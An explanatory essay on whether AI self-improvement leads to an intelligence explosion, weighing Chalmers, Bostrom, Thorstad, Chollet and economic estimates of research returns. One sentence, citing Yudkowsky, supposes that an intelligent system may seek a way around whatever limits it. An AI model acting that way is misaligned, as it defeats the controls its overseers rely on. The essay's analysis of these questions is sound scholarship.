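ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in unfamiliar games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI score was 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent six months later with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model.

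The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models. The higher figure also matters for judging what machines can do, because a company can sell the model and the software together. Whether Astra has reached the human level at these games depends on whether the software counts as part of the machine.

### Passing the human level one skill at a time

In September 2026, the same model could answer nearly every problem in a set designed to be too hard for it, yet with the standard software it still did much worse than ordinary people at unfamiliar games. Genewein and colleagues say current systems are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match a typical person overall. They name learning continually from experience, very long tasks and reliable planning as remaining weaknesses. The first machine to match a typical person at everything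 will therefore be far better than people at many things.

Chalmers's extension premise is easier to satisfy if a machine's abilities develop unevenly. If intelligence were a single scale, a machine would have to improve from the level of the average human to above that of the most intelligent one. With uneven abilities, it will have made much of that improvement before it counts as AI, and only its weakest skills will still have to improve. Some of those might stop near the human level, but it would be odd if all of them did.

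AI is most likely to stop improving near the human level at skills whose results only people can judge. A chess program can learn from who won each game, and software can check a formal proof. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a research question is worth asking, and experts may not recognise an answer that is better than their own. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and say it might stall AI progress. They suggest AI could help to write the tests, but nobody has shown how to measure general intelligence above the human level. Designing better AI also requires choosing good research questions, so a ceiling on this skill would directly affect Good's argument.

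## Whether smarter machines must design smarter machines still

A machine slightly more intelligent than any human would count as AI+, but AI++ has to exceed us by at least as much as we exceed mice. Chalmers's amplification premise is that AI++ will follow AI+ within decades. He supports it by turning Good's argument into a proof by mathematical induction, which works like a row of dominoes. If the first one falls, and each one that falls knocks over the next, they all fall.

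### The induction

Chalmers calls the first machine above the human level AI₁ and its creator AI₀. He writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them, and counts one system as significantly more intelligent than another if they differ by at least δ. AI₂ is a machine that AI₁ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI₁. AI₃ stands in the same relation to AI₂, and so on. The argument has three premises:

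- If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
- If there is an AIₙ, for any n above 0, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
- If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.

AI₁ exists by definition once there is AI+. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio, such as 10 per cent, and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times, so that enough steps add up to AI++. The remaining claim, that each machine will create the next, is empirical. It requires that a machine significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could. Chalmers calls the general idea the proportionality thesis. It holds that whenever designers become more intelligent, they become better at designing intelligent systems in the same proportion.

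Good's reasoning doesn't establish this. If a machine is better than people at designing machines, it can design a better one than people can, but that doesn't tell us how much better it would be.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system that we can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. In his 2012 reply to his commentators, he called the thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on it.

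### Three sequences

Suppose each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before. After n generations, intelligence is 1.1ⁿ times its starting level. This is 97 times after 48 generations and 107 times after 49, so the 49th machine is the first to exceed 100 times the starting level.

Now suppose the gains are 10 per cent, then 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, halving each time. Chalmers gives this as one way the proportionality thesis could fail. The total is

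1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

| Generations | Intelligence if every gain is 10 per cent | Intelligence if the gains halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

If the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer and each later gain is half the one before, every machine still designs a better one, but none is more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original designer. In Walsh's version, a system starts with an intelligence of 1 and gains ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and so on, so it approaches 2 but never exceeds it. He says most AI systems so far have shown diminishing returns of this general kind, with easy improvements at the start and great difficulty later.

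Improvement without an upper limit needn't amount to an explosion. If successive generations of machines gained 10 per cent, 10/2 per cent, 10/3 per cent, 10/4 per cent and so on, intelligence would eventually exceed any given level. But it would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to rise a hundredfold, which is roughly two trillion years at one generation a second.

In Yudkowsky's 1996 speed-up, successive steps take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. This sets when each machine arrives, but not how much better it is. With the halving gains, all those generations together make machines only 21 per cent more intelligent.

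If we combine this speed-up with steady gains of 10 per cent, the 49th machine would arrive in just under four years, though its designer would have less than a quarter of a microsecond to produce it. An explosion doesn't require such an absurdly short design time. If the speed-up stopped once the designers worked at 32 times their original speed, each later generation would take about 23 days, and the 49th would arrive after about 6.6 years. With no speed-up at all, it would take 98 years, which is a long time for a step that is supposed to take decades. Chalmers therefore also assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our brains.

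The AI researcher Drew McDermott, in his commentary on Chalmers, called the argument unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that McDermott had overlooked the definition of δ, which sets a minimum size for every step. Chalmers is right about the definition, but a machine's actual improvement on its predecessor can still fall below that minimum. In the halving sequence, the machine that AI₁ designs is just 5 per cent better than AI₁, so it is not an AI₂, and the chain ends at AI₁. McDermott can therefore accept the induction and deny that AI₂ will ever exist.

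McDermott also objected that nobody can extend a method without limit. Chalmers agreed that a single method was unlikely to get from AI to AI++, but he expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. This is plausible, but it assumes that the systems' intelligence grows fast enough to keep up with the difficulty of finding those methods.

### Reasons to believe the thesis

Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality comes from differences between people. He says Alan Turing was only somewhat better at designing things than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. A 10 per cent gain in design ability might therefore lead to breakthroughs that make the next machine much more than 10 per cent better.

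The example shows that a small advantage in ability can make a large difference to what someone achieves. But Turing's computer was not more intelligent than Turing, so the example is little evidence of how much intelligence a designer can put into a successor. Turing also built on centuries of mathematics, and a later inventor with the same talent would have found the easiest discoveries already made.

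A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a comparison that counts against the thesis. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teachers can teach other teachers, a superteacher could teach even better ones, and the result would be a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. As Chalmers says, we may be unable to train the first superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 per cent better than another may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. The limits of the brain would also bring diminishing returns.

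A defender of Good can reply that designing AI is different from teaching, because an engineer can enlarge a machine's memory but a teacher can't enlarge a pupil's brain. That may well be a good reply, but it relies on a fact about engineering. The two arguments have almost the same form, so the form alone can't show that machines will do what teachers don't.

If returns do diminish, Chalmers falls back on speed. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He suggests that it would be as far above us as we are above dogs, even if its methods of thinking were no better than ours. Walsh's example of a dog that thinks faster but still can't play chess seems to count against this. Walsh adds that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, and that a faster processor may not provide a short cut.

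Walsh and Chalmers can both be right, because they start with different minds. Speed multiplies abilities a mind already has, and Chalmers's imagined being already has a physicist's abilities. Walsh's example is a good objection to the hope that speed will supply a missing ability. Chalmers's example is also less straightforward than it looks, since much of the Manhattan Project was building factories for uranium and plutonium.

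### Choosing a scale

"Proportionate" has no meaning until we choose a scale, and Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. Suppose AI₀ scores 10 and each generation scores 10 per cent more than the last, so that the 49th scores about 1,070, over 100 times as much as AI₀. A sceptic could instead use the base-10 logarithm of the score, so that AI₀ scores 1, each generation adds about 0.04, and the 49th scores about 3. On this scale, the same 49th machine is only three times as intelligent as AI₀, and it would take 2,392 generations to produce a machine 100 times as intelligent.

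The AI researcher Hutter (2012) points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that changing the scale can also make steady progress look like an explosion. Suppose a chess program's ability, I, rises steadily towards 1, which is perfect play. If we measure it by 1/(1 − I) instead, the program scores 10 when I is 0.9 and 100 when I is 0.99, and its score rises to infinity as I approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, because a program at 0.999 plays only slightly better than one at 0.998.

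Hutter has also helped define a general measure of intelligence, based on how well an agent achieves its goals across all the environments it might face. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so nothing that scores above 0.01 could become 100 times as intelligent. But Hutter notes that a tiny difference in score might still decide who survives or holds power, much as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

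Chalmers's solution is to allow only scales that fit our ordinary judgments, so that a machine with 100 times the human score would deserve to be called superintelligent. This restriction is reasonable, but it means that nobody can choose a scale because it makes the proportionality thesis true and then assume that a very high score on it would be impressive.

### If intelligence is not one quantity

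The technology writer Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that intelligence has many dimensions and can't be measured on a single scale, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. If intelligence had only one dimension, we could rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses, cats and gorillas from least to most intelligent, but he says there is no scientific evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects engineers to face trade-offs between kinds of thinking, and to produce many kinds of minds that exceed us in some ways and fall short in others. He compares this to physical strength, where machines as a group outdo people but no single machine beats the average person at everything.

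Chalmers's version of the argument that replaces intelligence with particular abilities uses two of them, G and H. G might be programming. G′ is the ability to create systems that have G, and we measure it by the highest level of G that a system can give to a machine it makes. G is self-amplifying if we can create systems with more of it than we have, and if every increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′. Suppose the first machine has δ times as much G as we do. It can then create a machine with at least δ times its own G, and in general

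G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀)

H is an ability we care about, such as scientific reasoning. Chalmers requires only that a high enough level of G will bring any given level of H, so H can grow more slowly than G. If G grew by 10 per cent per generation and a hundredfold increase in H required a thousandfold increase in G, that increase in H would take 73 generations, instead of the 49 needed if H grew in proportion to G.

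The machines that do the designing don't even need to have H. Chalmers's example is happiness. Better designers may be no happier than worse ones, but they may be better at creating happy systems if they choose to.

This answers Kelly's main objection, since the squirrel's memory has no bearing on whether good programs can write better ones. It also helps with Daniel Dennett's complaint that any measure people devise will be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about. But the argument still depends on the proportionality thesis, now as the claim that G′ keeps pace with G, and that claim is no more obvious for programming than for intelligence.

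Another of Kelly's arguments bears on H. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He says that no amount of thought about existing research papers will reveal how cells age, because that takes experiments, which can go no faster than the living cells being studied. Programming ability might therefore explode while medicine advanced much more slowly. Chalmers accepts that it is an open question how closely different abilities correlate.

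### Brains, bodies and civilisations

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, objected in 2017 to the idea that intelligence is located in a brain. His essay was called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, although the Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* reproduces it under a milder title. Yudkowsky replied to it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

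Chollet argued that every intelligence is specialised for a particular body and environment. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

Yudkowsky answered that most of those possible problems have no pattern at all, whereas our world is full of patterns. His illustration is a series of coin tosses. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for one particular biased coin. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads, after M heads and N tails, as

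(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule soon does nearly as well on that coin, and it adapts to any other bias too. A person can also notice when heads and tails alternate, which Laplace's rule cannot detect. Some methods are therefore more general than others in any world with patterns. People can work on the Moon even though evolution never prepared them for it.

Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on civilisation. Children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence, and people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world. No individual could build a human-level AI. If one is ever built, it will be the work of billions of people over thousands of years, with the help of books, mathematics and computers. Chollet concluded that a superhuman AI, like any individual human, would be unable to build something greater than itself.

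Yudkowsky thought human geniuses were poor evidence, because all human brains have nearly the same design. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but that doesn't mean people can't. He also gave cases where one mind outdid the accumulated work of many. AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online.

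These cases refute any general rule that one mind can't do better than a civilisation. They are weaker evidence about designing AI, because Go and chess have fixed rules and a program can easily play millions of games, whereas AI researchers have to train large systems to find out whether an idea works. Yudkowsky himself guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but had the same computers, they might make progress only 50 times as fast. That would still be an enormous acceleration, but it is 95 per cent less than if progress sped up in proportion to thought.

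Chollet added that systems which improve themselves are common and don't explode. Better manufacturing robots make better manufacturing robots, and money earns more money. He argued that something else always becomes the bottleneck, so such systems can't sustain exponential growth. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has sustained it, and that some feedback loops, such as the one in a nuclear weapon, run far faster than others. The economy refutes Chollet's claim about exponential growth, but it has grown by a few per cent a year, so it is also an example of self-improvement without an explosion.

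Robin Hanson had already objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or only 90 points in 300 years, which might get people to the level of AI+ but not AI++.

Other commentators, including the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, had argued that AI would lack a body or a culture. Chalmers said that engineers could supply both, by giving the machine a robotic body and surrounding it with other intelligent systems. Adding these takes more resources than building a brain alone, but it doesn't change the structure of the argument. It also makes it harder to say what is improving itself. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. The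 best answer today may be a whole company, including its staff, chips and models.

Chollet still seems to reject an intelligence explosion, though he takes self-improvement seriously. In *François Chollet*, an interview clip from AI Podcast, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" and says that bottlenecks typically keep it from exploding. According to Summify's summary of one of his talks, he thinks human-level AI could arrive as early as 2030, and his laboratory prioritizes recursive self-improvement. The summary is a weak source, but it suggests that he now objects only to the idea of an explosion, not to the idea that human-level AI can be built.

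Chollet has also raised a different objection, in a post that Towell quotes and mostly disagrees with in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, where eventually the ball is so round that further improvement hardly matters. Even if he is right, a limit on the ratio doesn't limit the result. An engine can't turn more than 100 per cent of its fuel's energy into work, but a bigger engine with more fuel does more work. Similarly, a machine that learned as efficiently as possible could still pull far ahead of us by having more to learn from and more computers to think with.

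### Whether anyone would notice

Hutter asks what it would mean for intelligence to explode if nobody experienced it. He imagines a society of minds living in a simulated world inside a computer. If its owners use faster chips to speed up the whole simulation evenly, the inhabitants notice only that events outside seem to slow down. If the owners use the extra computing power to add more inhabitants, each individual remains as intelligent as before, though the society might become more capable.

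People outside would notice the acceleration at first. They could record what happened and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind, and eventually their instruments would fail to keep up. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so a society that stored its knowledge as efficiently as possible might look like noise to us, however intelligent it was.

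Chalmers was more inclined to think both groups would notice. The inhabitants would probably have something slower to compare themselves with, and better algorithms would change how they thought as well as how fast. Outsiders would probably see some effects of an explosion, if only briefly, although he agreed they were unlikely to see all of it.

Hutter's puzzle is hardest to answer for a simulation that has no effect on anything outside it. A company that paid for AI research would want something back, such as a drug or a faster chip, and outsiders could test whether the product worked without understanding how the machines had designed it. His simulated world still shows how speed could explode without intelligence increasing. If a thousand years of its history took place in an afternoon, with the same mistakes and discoveries, nobody in it would be any more intelligent.

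### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers speed, numbers and better algorithms together by asking about the returns on cognitive reinvestment. A system could use its thinking to get more computing power, faster chips or better algorithms, which would give it more thinking capacity to reinvest. The question is how much capacity it would gain each time.

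He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. If each neutron leads to k new ones on average, the reaction dies away when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew slowly because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, and a hundredfold increase would have taken less than a second instead of about 13 minutes. The outcome depended on both whether k exceeded 1 and how long each cycle took, as it does in the sequences of machines.

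One of Yudkowsky's three possibilities for AI is an "intelligence fizzle", in which k is below 1. Each improvement takes exponentially more work than the last, so a million minds as good as the mathematician John von Neumann's achieve only a little more than one. Kurzweil's answer fit this picture surprisingly well when Kelly asked him for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. He said that AI advanced one level at a time, and that each new level required exponentially more computation and complexity. Kelly thought this was almost the opposite of an explosion. Kurzweil still expected steady progress, because the inputs were growing exponentially too.

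In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI systems gradually take over more of the world's thinking, and economic growth speeds up without any one machine getting far ahead of the others. Growth could still become very fast by our standards. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's prediction that the economy would double in anywhere from a month to a year.

In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and each cycle is short, because a machine rewrites its own software or obtains more computers without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. Yudkowsky cites human evolution as support for this possibility. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently didn't become exponentially harder to improve. He admits that this argument is greatly oversimplified. It also concerns a different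 process, because natural selection improved those brains, rather than our ancestors designing their successors.

Yudkowsky himself points out a limit to the comparison with uranium. Uranium won't try to push a control rod out of a reactor, but an intelligent system may look for a way around whatever is slowing it down. Whether it finds one depends on the obstacle. Yudkowsky left the size of the returns as an open problem, and people who have since tried to estimate it disagree. Naam, for instance, calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

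## Diminishing returns to research

Whether better machines lead to a runaway sequence depends on how quickly the research gets harder. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied this for human researchers in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They examined a range of industries, products and firms, and found that ideas had become harder to find everywhere they looked.

They treat the growth rate of a technology as the product of two quantities:

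growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Research productivity is the growth that each researcher contributes. It falls if the number of researchers rises while growth stays the same. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to measure the returns to research, reports that Bloom and colleagues count researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' wages. This keeps a pay rise from being counted as extra work.

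Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of more than 18. If productivity fell at a steady rate, the industry had to double its research effort roughly every ten years to maintain the pace.

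Erdil and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues could use only technologies for which they could match the progress to the research behind it, so their cases were not a random sample. They left out the falling price of light, for example, because it depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they didn't know how to add up that research. Still, none of the cases they could measure showed research becoming more productive.

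### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses these findings to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that we have good reason to expect their intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours.

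His first reason is that such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim needs extraordinary evidence. In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model that implied an infinite world population by 2026. The population had grown faster and faster for much of the century, but growth then slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

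A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Thorstad's paper, replied that accelerating growth isn't so extraordinary. Some analyses find that the world economy has sped up throughout recorded history, and an explosion would continue the pattern. But the population model also extended a long accelerating trend, and that model failed. Such a trend makes an explosion less strange, but it doesn't make one likely.

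Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody replaces the fish. The easiest fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent.

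Machines might be better at research than people. Research slows down partly because people have to master more and more existing knowledge before they can add to it, and Thorstad agrees that machines would be good at this. But he says the main difficulty is that the remaining discoveries get harder, because any sensible researcher, human or not, makes the easiest ones first.

Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks and physical constraints will slow growth. His fifth reason is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues' survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers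 would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

This evidence depends partly on the choice of scale. In the Elo system used to rate chess and Go players, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as many points as the opponent. If a program gains 400 rating points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither measures how much better the program would be at research.

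Thorstad invites his opponents to produce a measure of performance that does grow exponentially. Chan and colleagues cite one from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. That length doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. This meets Thorstad's request, but computing power also grew exponentially over those years, and a machine that can do tasks twice as long is not obviously twice as good at designing AI.

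### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the gap between Turing and the average person. Thorstad raises two sound objections. The first is that this gap is evidence about only one moment, the start of computing, which was unusually favourable. Sceptics can accept that the thesis was true then but deny that it will stay true through many generations of machines. The second is that Chalmers moves from intelligence to design ability without justification, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but didn't design computers.

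Bostrom offers a more detailed argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), based on a formula:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is the amount of optimization power, or quality-adjusted design effort, needed to add one unit of intelligence. Bostrom gives five reasons to expect it to stay low. Three are that engineers could improve the first brain emulation, give a system far more to read, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that all three would help but sees no reason to think they would lead to superintelligence. He says people already have the Library of Congress, and it has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom's other two reasons are that one clever insight might be enough and that machines with good enough general reasoning might rapidly improve themselves. Thorstad replies that these only restate the hope of an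 intelligence explosion.

Bostrom then supposes that a machine's design effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially:

dI/dt = c × I

Here t is time and c is a constant. If recalcitrance instead falls in proportion to 1/I, the equation becomes

dI/dt = c × I²

and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. To justify the second assumption, Bostrom appeals to the history of computing. If capacity doubled every 18 months while people put in a constant effort, then each added unit must have taken less and less work.

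Thorstad says this misreads the history in two ways. Hardware capacity is not intelligence, and effort rose eighteenfold rather than staying constant. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

The first correction seriously weakens Bostrom's argument, but the second weakens it much less than Thorstad thinks. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, so it rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. A doubling in 2014 took 18 times as much effort as one in 1971, but it added about three million times as many transistors. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit, so for hardware it fell almost as fast as he assumed. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, his conclusion would hold despite Bloom and colleagues' findings.

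### When the workforce grows too

Research productivity fell in the chip industry, but chips kept improving because companies hired more researchers. Companies can't keep adding researchers forever, because the supply of people is limited. But if AI systems do the research, they can increase their own number and ability by improving their software.

A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* argued, as the main objection to Thorstad, that each doubling of intelligence can be harder than the last and still arrive sooner if the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty. The argument requires only that investment in AI research keeps lowering the price of a year of a researcher's work, so it doesn't depend on a precise concept of intelligence.

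Chan and colleagues express the contest between these two effects in an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of the software. If this year's methods need a third as much computing as last year's to train an equally good model, A has tripled.
- t is time, so dA/dt is how fast the software improves.
- E is the effective amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) measures how much it helps to add researchers at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many make progress twice as fast. If they duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1.
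- β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If β is 0, a given team achieves the same percentage improvement every year. If β is above 0, the team's percentage improvement shrinks.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = E^λ ÷ A^β

The falling productivity that Bloom and colleagues found appears here as A^β. If E stays the same, growth slows as A rises. But suppose that AI does all the research and that labour grows in proportion to software quality, so that E = k × A for some constant k. Then

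(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. If r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, and progress speeds up. If r equals 1, growth is steady, and if r is below 1, growth fades.

Researchers can already estimate r from human research. When a technology grows at a steady rate, E^λ and A^β must be growing equally fast, so r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the research effort. This is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of effort. From 1971 to 2014, transistors per chip doubled about 21.5 times, while the research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings, so r is about 5.

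So even the standard example of falling research productivity has an r far above 1, though software research might not. Bloom and colleagues derive their measure of effort from spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. As Chan and colleagues note, r is lower if only labour increases, which is what would happen in a software-driven explosion.

The assumption that E rises in proportion to A also needs defending. If a software improvement halves the computing it takes to run a model, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and the assumption holds exactly. If the improvement makes training cheaper, a company gets a more capable model instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, which they admit is questionable. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also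 assumes that research labour is proportional to the level of software.

If intelligence grows slowly, as Thorstad argues, labour might grow only as A^c, where c is below 1. Progress would then speed up only if c × r were above 1. If c were one half, for instance, a fourfold improvement in software would only double the effective workforce, and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to speed up.

### A worked example

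To see how fast progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. These are averages of estimates that Ho and Whitfill (2025) give for three areas of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. λ minus β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

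Better software alone currently halves the computing it takes to train a given model about every 4.5 months, so Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the first doubling. Nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software is 512 times as good as at the start, and progress is more than ten times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

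Nine doublings at a steady pace take about 40 months. If the sign of λ − β is reversed, making it −0.39, each doubling takes 1.31 times as long as the last, and nine take about 150 months.

| Doublings of software quality | Months if λ − β = 0.39 | Months if λ = β | Months if λ − β = −0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 18.1 |
| 6 | 15.2 | 27.0 | 58.9 |
| 9 | 17.3 | 40.5 | 150.7 |

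Software still improves 512-fold in the mirror case, but it takes more than 12 years. When r is below 1, progress keeps slowing down but doesn't stop.

The 17-month figure is less certain than r, because the speed depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. If both were half as large, r would still be about 1.4, but nine doublings would take 25 months. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, though they hope the ratio is more reliable. They also consider a λ above 1 unrealistic. If λ were 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but most studies of research find that extra researchers partly get in one another's way.

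### Estimates of r for AI

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each area, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of authors. For results, they used existing estimates of how quickly better methods had reduced the computing needed for a given performance. They then used Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

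The central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 per cent intervals were very wide: about 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two areas. An explosion looks quite possible on these figures, but in the two areas where the interval includes values below 1, it also looks quite possible that progress would fizzle out.

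Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. The company's computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing counts for two-thirds of the research effort, which is roughly its share of OpenAI's research budget, the combined effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold. That puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold.

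None of these estimates accounts for limited computing. In a software-driven explosion, AI researchers would multiply while the computing for their experiments stayed roughly fixed. In Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction, only the one-third of research effort that comes from labour can grow, so progress speeds up only if r exceeds 3. All their central estimates are below 3. Whether the correction is right depends on how well extra labour can substitute for computing.

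### What could be wrong with the estimates

Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort. Language models use residual connections, for example, which draw heavily on work in computer vision, so a count of papers on language misses some of the research behind them. This could make an estimate of r badly wrong. Suppose software quality doubles three times while the number of papers in one narrow area doubles twice, which makes r 1.5. If research in the wider field that contributed ideas doubled only once, the true r is 3.

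A narrow measure often grows faster because a new field starts small, so using a broader one would tend to raise r. But Ho and Whitfill mention that ideas from outside the leading companies may be less useful because nobody has tested them on the largest models. If so, the narrow measure is more accurate.

The measure of results has problems as well. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each area, not yearly records, so they had to assume that progress was constant. They think reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up. Better records may not solve the problem. Erdil and colleagues report that in many practical cases, no measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. Research effort obviously does matter, so data that don't show its effect are a weak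 basis for forecasting an explosion.

A more worrying problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the gains that these studies credit to researchers may have depended on bigger computers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which Chan and colleagues cite, supports the view that some software improvements depend on scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and relatively small ones when it uses little.

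If computing stopped growing, researchers would have fewer chances to find improvements of this kind. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at Forethought, lowers his own estimate of r for a similar reason. Each increase in computing power may have given researchers a new set of easy discoveries, and with fixed hardware they would have to keep working on the old set. This could easily change the conclusion. If half of the measured growth in software quality depended on bigger computers, the r of 1.4 in the worked example falls to 0.7.

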